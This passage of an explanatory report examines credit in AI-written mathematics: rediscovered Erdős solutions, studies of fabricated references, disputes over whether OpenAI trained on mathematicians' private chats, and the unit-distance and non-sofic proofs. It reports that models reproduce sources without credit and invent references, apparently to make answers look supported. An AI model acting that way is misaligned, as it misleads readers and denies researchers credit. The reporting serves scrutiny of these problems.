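In the last group the model found existing work and reported it, as an author should. In the other eight cases it offered an argument of its own, so uncited borrowing is a risk, and three of those eight turned out to be in the literature. The sample is tiny. The team at one point believed that nine solutions were new, but cut the number to five after further searching and advice from outside experts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put it at four. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty,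 and found that searching the literature took longer than checking the proofs.

They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source, and they looked for it in Aletheia's reasoning traces. For Problem 659, they confirmed from the logs that the model had not opened a 2014 blog post containing much of the same argument. For Problem 1089, the model never reached the 1981 paper with the answer, but it mentioned its sequel many times in the trace. The team thought this was very likely a case of unacknowledged reproduction. But they could not rule out leakage from training in any of the three rediscoveries, even with access to the logs and with Google DeepMind staff on the project.

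Problem 333, which Barreto announced as solved that Christmas, shows how credit can be lost within a single answer. A member of the team was able to correct the announcement because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman. But the model went through the paper's argument without naming its authors and gave the reference only in the last line, so an editor shortening the answer could easily have removed the credit.

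The three-in-eight figure does not apply to the famous problems that AI solved later in 2026. Feng and colleagues think rediscovery was common in their sample because the solutions were so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a human had found them. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis had already been published, so any uncited borrowing there would involve methods rather than a whole solution.

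A wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems provides a larger but less uniform record. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026 and found 57 problems listed under AI working alone, 24 where people later found comparable literature, and 37 where AI had built on known literature. These counts do not give a rate, because volunteers record whatever they notice and a problem may appear in more than one category.

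### An earlier test of borrowed ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked directly for borrowed ideas. They gave 13 specialists in language processing 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. A system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents as new proposals, and the other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to demonstrate their systems. The specialists scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit.

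The specialists gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who had written the supposed sources, and they confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. This figure counts whole documents, most of them proposals that nobody had yet carried out. It may be too low, since the specialists had limited time to search. The specialists did not examine human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study cannot show whether people borrow less. The models are also at least two generations older than those that produced the 2026 proofs.

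The automatic check's failure is probably the more lasting result. The system that wrote the proposals searched an academic database for related papers, narrowed them to the ten most similar, and had a model compare each with the proposal. This removed only about 1% of proposals, and all those that scored 5 had passed. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 known papers and tested several detection methods on the results. They found the methods inadequate, even though each disguised proposal had only one source.

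### Fabricated references on request

The simplest way to measure fabrication is to ask a model for references and look them up. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that appeared in none of four large indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 18% in Walters and Wilder's test, which let the models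 choose what to cite. Also, 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves published fabrications, so the models had no genuine source to recall for those passages.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Declining is the right response when a model cannot supply a reliable reference, but only two of the 26 models did it often. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate overall, but it got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right in only 54.6% of its responses.

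The mistakes also affect who gets credit. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented. That may be because much of the training text shortens author lists to the first author's name and "et al."

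Models also invent references when they work on mathematical problems. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) had eight models with downloadable weights attempt research-level problems and examined the references in their reasoning. They judged 17.6% of the 19,864 mentions to be fake, and 54% of the reasoning traces contained at least one fake. The newer models produced 5.0 times as many fakes as the older ones, but they mentioned 5.6 times as many references, so each mention was about a tenth less likely to be fake.

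A lack of knowledge does not explain all of this fabrication. Son and colleagues gave one model 500 problems twice, the second time with instructions to attempt the actual problem and point out any unresolved steps. The share of responses that another model labelled as containing fabricated references fell from 38% to 7%. The weights were the same both times, so the drop did not come from added knowledge. It fits the idea that models add references to make an answer look supported, and it shows that whoever writes the prompt has some control over the problem.

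### Fabricated references in papers

Rates in papers are much lower, because authors write or check most references themselves. The rates are also harder to compare, since some studies count references and others count papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references never match any database, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. An audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz, identified individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed fabrications in papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that the detection company GPTZero had flagged and its staff had confirmed. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, scanned papers from several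 conferences with their own software. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked 50 surveys about language models by reading their source files.

| Where | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints on arXiv, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | References, estimated excess | 0.39% |
| Biomedical journal papers, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | References, estimated excess | 0.27% |
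| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (The Lancet) | Papers with at least one fabrication | 1 in 277 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (GPTZero's data) | Papers with at least one confirmed fabrication | 53 of 4,841 |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | Papers with at least two likely fabrications | About 1 in 20 |
| Surveys of language models, 2025–26 (İlter) | References, checked individually | 0.14% |

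Estimates of how often references are fabricated depend heavily on the method. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical journals is about one in 370. Their estimate is for a single month near the end of a steep rise, while the Lancet figure averages over several years, but timing explains only part of the gap. The two NeurIPS counts also differ, perhaps because Russinovich and colleagues include real titles with badly wrong author lists and report likely cases.

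İlter's study also shows that automatic audits can be wrong. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of references were untraceable, but withdrew that figure in November after finding that the software had misread PDF files, for example by running identifiers into the text that followed them. The new check found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications, and two of those nine carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. Zhao and colleagues compare their results with earlier years, which cancels out reading errors that stay constant, but they caution that their matching is less reliable for heavily mathematical papers.

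The studies all found that fabricated references became more common. The Lancet audit found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. At a computing-education conference, confirmed fabrications rose from 3 to 17 in a year, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026). Better models have not prevented the increase, because more authors use them and many do not check the results.

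Reviewers do not reliably catch fabricated references either. In GPTZero's data, three to five experts had reviewed each NeurIPS paper that contained them. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. They estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, who do not set out to check reference lists.

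Fabricated references also shift credit towards established researchers. When the names in them matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If AI-written mathematics follows this pattern, less established authors such as Martínez-Zoroa are the most likely to lose credit.

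Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for fabricated references at a cost of about four cents a paper. But their software can only check references that are present. The sphere-packing manuscript could pass such a check, because Miller's complaint was about a paper missing from its bibliography.

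## Did private conversations with chatbots feed the companies' own results?

Miller's missing source was a published paper. In two other disputes over OpenAI's results, the possible source is unpublished work that mathematicians had typed into the company's products. A literature search can't find such work, and OpenAI holds most of the records that would show whether the unpublished work contributed to the results. Nobody has yet shown that it did in either case.

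An unpublished idea could reach a company's proof through the chats in two ways. The researchers or the model could read a conversation while working on the problem, or the model could be trained on the conversation before anyone gives it the problem. A company could also hear a rumour that somebody has solved a problem and decide that it deserves a large effort, without learning anything about the method. The model could also find the argument independently, using only published work.

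### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Thom, a professor at TU Dresden, co-wrote the 2019 theorem on which Astra's non-sofic group depends. Soon after the August release, Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck. The fullest account of the exchange is The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, a blog post that gets Levent Alpöge's first name wrong but quotes the emails. Thom wrote that Thom and a colleague in Dresden had for months been using ChatGPT to discuss "the expander matching problem" and extensions of Thom's work with Gábor Kun. Thom asked whether those conversations were part of the training data, and whether the model could access them while it reasoned.

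Sellke answered in one sentence: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom returned to this answer in September, after OpenAI said it could not rule out that users' data had contributed indirectly to its Navier–Stokes proof. On the social network Mastodon, Thom argued that Sellke could only have meant direct access, because nobody can rule out training without inspecting the training data, and Sellke had mentioned no such inspection. Thom called the answer "materially misleading" and, looking back, "plainly dishonest". Heise online's *Streit um KI-Beweise* (2026) reported the question on 10 September, and The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* treated it as a second challenge to the company within days. OpenAI did not promptly comment to The Verge, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не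 використала його роботу* (2026).

The published evidence does not establish the charge of dishonesty. OpenAI's September caveat concerned other users and a later model, so it does not prove that Sellke's answer about Astra was false. The answer was true, though curt, if someone at OpenAI had searched Astra's training data. Otherwise, Sellke claimed more than the company knew. Thom has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for the denial, which would show whether anyone had searched.

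Thom is suspicious mainly because of the route the proof took. Most specialists had expected a non-sofic group to come from the theory of quantum games, and Thom did not consider his approach with Kun the main line of attack. It was therefore surprising that Astra took that approach and handled its techniques in such detail. The subject of the chats also seems close to the new part of the proof, a way to match separate expanders.

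The 2016 and 2019 papers were public, and OpenAI's manuscript cites both. A model that can try many approaches quickly has less reason than a human specialist to stay with the most promising one. According to Scientific American, Thom has described the argument as "creative and at the same time elementary", and a short proof from published theorems is easier to find without help than a long one. The choice of approach is so far only weak evidence that private chats contributed to the proof. A step that appears in the chats and the proof but in no earlier paper would be much stronger evidence, and the posts quoted by The CyberSec Guru do not identify one.

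Thom's objection to the word "de-identified" applies regardless of what happened in this case. A company de-identifies a conversation by removing the user's name and account details. That protects someone who asked about an illness, because the sensitive fact is whose illness it is. In unpublished mathematics, the sensitive part is the idea itself, and de-identification, as Thom put it, "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". It also makes attribution harder, because a later author would need the name to give credit.

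### What each side proved about fluids

The second dispute involves Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked privately for about a year on equations related to Navier–Stokes. They used Claude, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other models, and put their drafts into Codex throughout. Buckmaster calls the work a personal collaboration that neither of their employers backed.

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

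∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is the external force on it. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. When ν = 0, the system becomes the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

An outside force f makes a breakdown easier to construct. Anyone can write down a flow whose speed grows without bound and then define f as whatever balances the first equation, but f will usually grow without bound too. Versions C and D of the official prize problem, which ask for a breakdown in infinite space and in a repeating box, require f to stay smooth. The terms describing the motion must therefore become enormous and still cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth remainder.

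Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and proved similar results for two related systems, including the Boussinesq equations, which add buoyancy. OpenAI proved two different theorems. One shows that the Euler equations can break down with no force at all, which is harder because Buckmaster and Alpöge could choose any smooth force, including zero. The other shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, can break down under a smooth force when the fluid starts at rest. This settles the prize problem as written, but not whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without a force.

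### From the pair's first proof to OpenAI's announcement

Buckmaster gave the pair's dates in a public statement, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports them alongside the dates the company published.

| Date (2026) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The pair obtain their main results on the Euler and Boussinesq equations | Buckmaster |
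| 22 August | They verify the first AI-written proof in Lean and begin turning it into readable papers | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and launch agents on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing resources | Buckmaster |
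| 5 September | The agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check; its researchers speak to Buckmaster | Both |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes, 12 hours after the pair announce their results | Both |

If the date of 1 September is right, the agents were already running when Buckmaster sent his email, so it cannot have prompted the effort. However, Buckmaster says that information about the pair's progress had reached OpenAI before he sent it. Bubeck says that Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee unprompted that week.

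OpenAI describes an effort that began with groups of agents working on the open Millennium problems, a few other important problems and a set of easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find the Euler breakdown. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. After the 88-hour run, GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Work on all the problems used about 300 billion tokens, somewhat less than half of them on Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars".

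The two sides disagree about how much people contributed to this run. In a first message to Alpöge, Bubeck wrote that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input", but Buckmaster later said this had turned out to be untrue. OpenAI itself says that staff chose the problems, moved the agents and had Codex pass insights between groups. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both accounts can be right, since people can direct a search without supplying its ideas. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts.

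### The argument over authorship

On 6 September OpenAI's researchers and Buckmaster discussed how to publish. Bubeck had already told Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" should go to the pair. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two proposals. In the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. Buckmaster declined both.

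Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck gave a different account on 8 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said no one had ever asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. By his account, the idea was for Buckmaster to lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he had remarked that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". Bubeck thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also said the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, which made it hard to treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

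These accounts overlap more than the exchange suggests. Buckmaster's second proposal concerned the Navier–Stokes paper, and Bubeck does not deny wanting Alpöge off that paper. The remaining dispute is whether Bubeck ever tried to reduce the credit for the Euler result, for which OpenAI's announcement recognised the pair's priority.

Bubeck and Buckmaster agree that Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would risk a career by going public. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words", but said the remark was a response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity. No independent inquiry has examined the calls. Even a full recording would reveal little about where the model's ideas came from, unless someone on the calls had described the training data.

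### What OpenAI denied and what it could not exclude

| Route | Navier–Stokes proof | Non-sofic group |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to chats | Denied | Denied |
| Training on chats | Not excluded on 8 September; partly denied on 9 September | Apparently denied, with no basis given |
| Rumour of a solution | Confirmed | No rumour reported |
| Independent discovery | OpenAI's explanation, with the rumour as the prompt to start | What Sellke's denial implies |

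OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work by any means before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed". Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts, and that the model ran on secure computers without live web access. The agents had a stored copy of the internet, but that would not normally contain private Codex sessions.

Training on private conversations is harder to rule out. Buckmaster asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or could access them. They replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and says they did not answer. In its announcement two days later, OpenAI said it was unlikely but possible that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models.

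The next day OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system "in any way, including training", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. That period began about 9 July and includes the pair's breakthrough of 15 August, so if the statement is correct, the prompts closest to the result did not contribute. But the statement does not cover roughly the first ten months of the project, and it names only Buckmaster. OpenAI has not published the investigation behind it, so outsiders can only guess why the company chose two months. It may have stopped adding user data to its training data in early July, or the account settings may have excluded the prompts.

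The parties do, however, agree about the rumour. Altman confirmed that OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one, and OpenAI says it later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Such a rumour is valuable even without any mathematics in it, because someone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a problem that has been unsolved for decades learns that current models may be able to solve it.

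Buckmaster suspected that more than this had leaked. The pair had quietly chosen to approach the prize problem through a smooth force, a route that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened and few others were following, so Buckmaster was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof also used a force. However, OpenAI did not mention a method when it described the rumour. The agents also received all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, so a model working through them would have considered a force without any tip.

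The theorems and proofs also provide some evidence for independent discovery. OpenAI's agents reached an unforced Euler result that Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have, and Altman said after seeing the pair's papers that the approaches appeared to be different. Outside specialists can test that claim because both sides have published their proofs. Clear differences would make copying less likely, though a hint might have led the model to a fruitful approach without leaving a recognisable step in the proof. Similarities would not by themselves show copying, since both sides could have drawn on the same papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Even if OpenAI's work was independent of Buckmaster and Alpöge, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would be due the same credit.

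### Evidence that could settle the disputes

OpenAI holds the access logs, which would record any search of users' conversations and so show whether there was direct access. As The Pioneer noted, the company has released neither the full logs of the agents nor the materials from its own investigation. It would also have to show that the access logs are complete. Brown said that the company's monitoring once ran only on released products, not during evaluations, and The Next Web recalled an earlier incident that no monitoring system caught. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence than a complete log would be.

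To settle the training question, auditors would have to search the training data for each version of the model. They would start with the settings on the mathematicians' accounts and the dates of their conversations, then establish which collections of user data went into which version. For Navier–Stokes, they would have to check at least two versions, because OpenAI changed models during the run.

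De-identification complicates such an audit because once a company has removed the account names, it can no longer find a user's conversations by looking up the user. It can still search by content. The mathematicians may have kept their drafts and chat histories, and an outside auditor could search OpenAI's data for distinctive formulas and phrases from those records without making the records or the data public.

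A search for matching text could still miss some kinds of influence. A company can train a model to predict the words of a chat, but it can also train on people's ratings of the model's replies, or turn a user's problem into a practice exercise. With ratings or exercises, the original wording may never enter the training data. An auditor would need records of how the company produced the derived data, which is why it matters that Thom asked OpenAI to define its phrase about de-identified data. A match would not establish influence either, because a chat can be in the training data without having affected the proof.

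If a model retrained without the chats still found the proof, the chats were not necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because agents make random choices and the same model might fail on a second attempt. The experimenters would have to repeat the search several times with models trained with and without the chats. Only OpenAI could run this experiment, and a single run of the search cost millions.

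A cheaper test would use another company's model that had never received the conversations, had been trained only on data from before OpenAI published its proof, and had no internet access. Alpöge's test of Claude Fable on the August problems shows that such an experiment is practical. If the model found a non-sofic group using the theorems of Kun and Thom, that would show that the published papers were enough, but Astra could still have used other sources. Claude would be a poor choice for the Navier–Stokes problem, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Claude on theirs.

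Some of the missing facts listed by The Next Web are simple: which products and subscription plans the pair used, and whether the terms made their data eligible for training. The mathematicians can supply the first from their own accounts, and OpenAI can supply the second without revealing anything about its models.

### What data settings and EU law reveal

As Mills reported, OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what business customers enter or receive. People with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. Even then, rating a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down can still let OpenAI train on the whole conversation.

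Thom switched training off on 29 June, about a month before OpenAI announced the non-sofic group, according to Notebookcheck. The discussions in Dresden had gone on for months, so earlier conversations may have been eligible for training. Thom cannot tell from the setting whether OpenAI selected any of them, or what it made from them. Users also cannot check that the company respects their choice.

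Thom's complaint is that a company could improve its models with users' unpublished research and then race the same users to publication, without their consent and without crediting them. Whether Thom could have opted out sooner matters for whether OpenAI had permission to use the conversations, but it does not settle who deserves credit. Mathematicians are free to use an idea they hear in a seminar, but they still have to say whose it was.

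"Improving our models" can mean that a stranger reads a user's work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that humans read real ChatGPT prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. Hundreds of contractors sometimes see whole conversations, though not usernames, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but admits that some can slip through. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review. The stated aims of OpenAI's programme include making ChatGPT less flattering, and neither report connects the programme to mathematics.

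European law gives users some right to know about this. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data is responsible for informing them (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Under EU data protection law, people in the EU can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. But that law does not cover data that nobody can link to a person any more, so the right is weakest for the de-identified material at issue here.

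The EU's AI Act also requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, they must state whether that content included users' interactions with the model. This could confirm that a company trains on chats in general, but the summary does not list individual conversations, so Thom could not learn from it whether OpenAI used the ones from Dresden. The requirement also applies only once a model is on the market, and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was an internal one, still in training when OpenAI announced the proof.

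## What is a proof worth when it joins ideas from several fields but credits them poorly?

Many of the AI-written proofs join published results that nobody had combined before. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this kind of unnoticed connection "undiscovered public knowledge". For example, one set of papers shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, but neither set cites the other, so nobody notices that A may affect C.

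### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut, turning the skin white or blue. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, clumped together too easily. Other researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, makes platelets less likely to clump, and helps blood vessels stay open. Swanson found no article connecting the two literatures and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

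This was only a hypothesis, since a measurable change in the blood might be too small to help a patient. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not for the others.

Swanson named the papers on both sides, so a doctor could look up each link, judge the evidence and work out what a trial should measure. Without the references, the article would have offered little more than a claim that fish oil helps people with cold fingers.

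In mathematics the argument is the evidence, so someone reading a theorem with a Lean proof can be certain of the conclusion without knowing who first thought of any step. If missing sources make such a proof less valuable, it must be for some reason other than doubt about the conclusion.

### How number theory settled a problem about points

The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid with carefully chosen spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, two points are √65 apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical gaps add up to 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those neighbours one unit away.

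The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by 17, another such prime, doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But it also makes the distance about four times longer, so the grid needs many more points before most of them have all their neighbours. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed ε > 0, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs, for one fixed ε.

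The mathematicians who checked the proof published a shorter version of it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). They treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i² = −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system made by adding a root of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. The degree of the field measures how large the system is, and adding i gives degree 2. The proof uses fields of degree 2f, in which each number has f complex coordinates, and lets f grow. In outline, it goes like this:

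1. Find many numbers in the field that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. In the ordinary grid, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1. In a field of high degree, one prime can split into f such pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. Not every combination corresponds to a number, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes. One class must therefore contain many of them, and comparing its members produces the numbers needed.
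2. Take the points of a suitable grid in f complex dimensions that lie inside a bounded window. Adding a number from step 1 moves a point by one unit in every coordinate, so a point far enough from the edge stays in the window.
3. Keep one coordinate of each point and discard the rest. The points now lie in the plane, and each pair from step 2 is still exactly one unit apart.
4. Count the points and the pairs. There are at most A^f points, and twice the number of pairs is at least B^f, where A and B do not depend on f.

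If B is larger than A, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. With A = 10 and B = 11, the power is about 1.04 however large f becomes. In the worked example by Alon and colleagues, it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, later reached about 1.014. The lowest known upper limit on the power, from 1984, is 4/3.

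Most of the components already existed. The argument about classes in step 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007. A and B stay fixed only if the grids do not become too sparse as the dimension rises. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 work provides infinite towers of fields for which this holds. In 2021, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna showed how to build such towers with infinitely many primes that split completely at every level. Researchers had used similar towers for error-correcting codes and sphere packing since the 1980s.

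The model's main new step in this plane geometry problem was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. Sawin explains that people had missed this because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and stay in it. Every such field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Sawin's coauthor Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree grow, and found the idea "very scary" because it is hard to keep track of what happens.

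### What people found by tracing the sources

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard wrote in the same paper that the AI-written manuscript did not properly reference the history of closely related ideas in the literature. The paper supplied many of those references, and the mathematics improved as well. The original argument balanced the number of splitting primes against the sparseness of the grid. The 2021 result of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna allows arbitrarily many splitting primes, so Alon and colleagues call the AI's version "unnecessarily subtle". Sawin also noticed that a single splitting prime is enough. The model would have found a simpler proof if it had looked more closely at the literature.

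OpenAI published the experts' explanation alongside the proof, so later authors could work from both. By August, OpenAI listed five papers as subsequent research:

- Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which held that any large set of numbers must have close to the maximum possible number of different sums or of different products.
- Pohoata applied splitting primes to the Elekes–Rónyai problem, which concerns how few values a polynomial in two variables can take on a grid of inputs.
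- Saha, Xu and Ye showed, under a standard hardness assumption, that finding the two most distant points in a set takes roughly as long as comparing every pair, once the number of dimensions grows with the set.
- Goh and Hatami studied how much two parties must communicate to decide whether one party's point lies on the other's line.
- Lee, Pohoata and Zhu studied repeated distances in a grid built from number fields.

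OpenAI chose this list and had an interest in showing that its result was useful, but the range of subjects is still good evidence that the method is useful beyond the original problem. Thomas Bloom had predicted something like this in May. Bloom judges an AI-written proof by whether it has taught people anything new about the problem, and here the answer was a moderate yes. The proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, though it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Bloom then became a co-author of the first paper on OpenAI's list.

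### The extra work in the non-sofic proof

Swanson only had to place the two literatures side by side. In mathematics, two known theorems often don't quite fit together, and making them fit can be the hard part. Astra's non-sofic group is an example. Kun's theorem gives many separate expanders, but the theorem by Kun and Thom needs one, so the model had to find a group that closed this gap.

Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In the email to OpenAI reproduced in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (Thom, 2026), Thom described the central proposition as "a really clever use" of Thom and Kun's earlier theorem, but said that its short proof needed no new techniques. So the creative part was choosing a group to which the theorem applied. Thom had always hoped that this theory would have a major application but had not found the right setting, and said the solution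 was partly a relief.

Scientific American reported that some mathematicians had found the result less novel than it first appeared, and described it as pasting together ideas from the literature. The description is right about where the techniques came from but understates the difficulty. Kun and Thom had both theorems from 2019 and knew them better than anyone else, yet they did not find the group.

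Other mathematicians quickly built on the proof. MathWorld lists a paper by Francesco Fournier-Facio, dated 14 August, on a non-sofic group in which no positive power of a non-identity element equals the identity. Kun and Thom followed on 20 August with a paper on non-sofic groups made from simpler components, based on the ideas behind Astra's central proposition. Thom called this "my way to react" and saw it as a natural next step in connecting the result to the rest of mathematics. Ersoy published a further family of non-sofic groups on 30 October.

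The manuscript's references may have helped here, since specialists could go straight to the theorems the proof used. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Collas notes that OpenAI's account of the argument relies on an unrefereed preprint by Kun that contains typographical errors. Because OpenAI cited the preprint, readers can see this weakness and know which paper needs a cleaner exposition.

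### The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis

The October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis they all have real part exactly ½. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any band of fixed width inside the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

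This means the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the error is at most about 10⁷⁰, ignoring slower-growing factors. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10⁴⁰.

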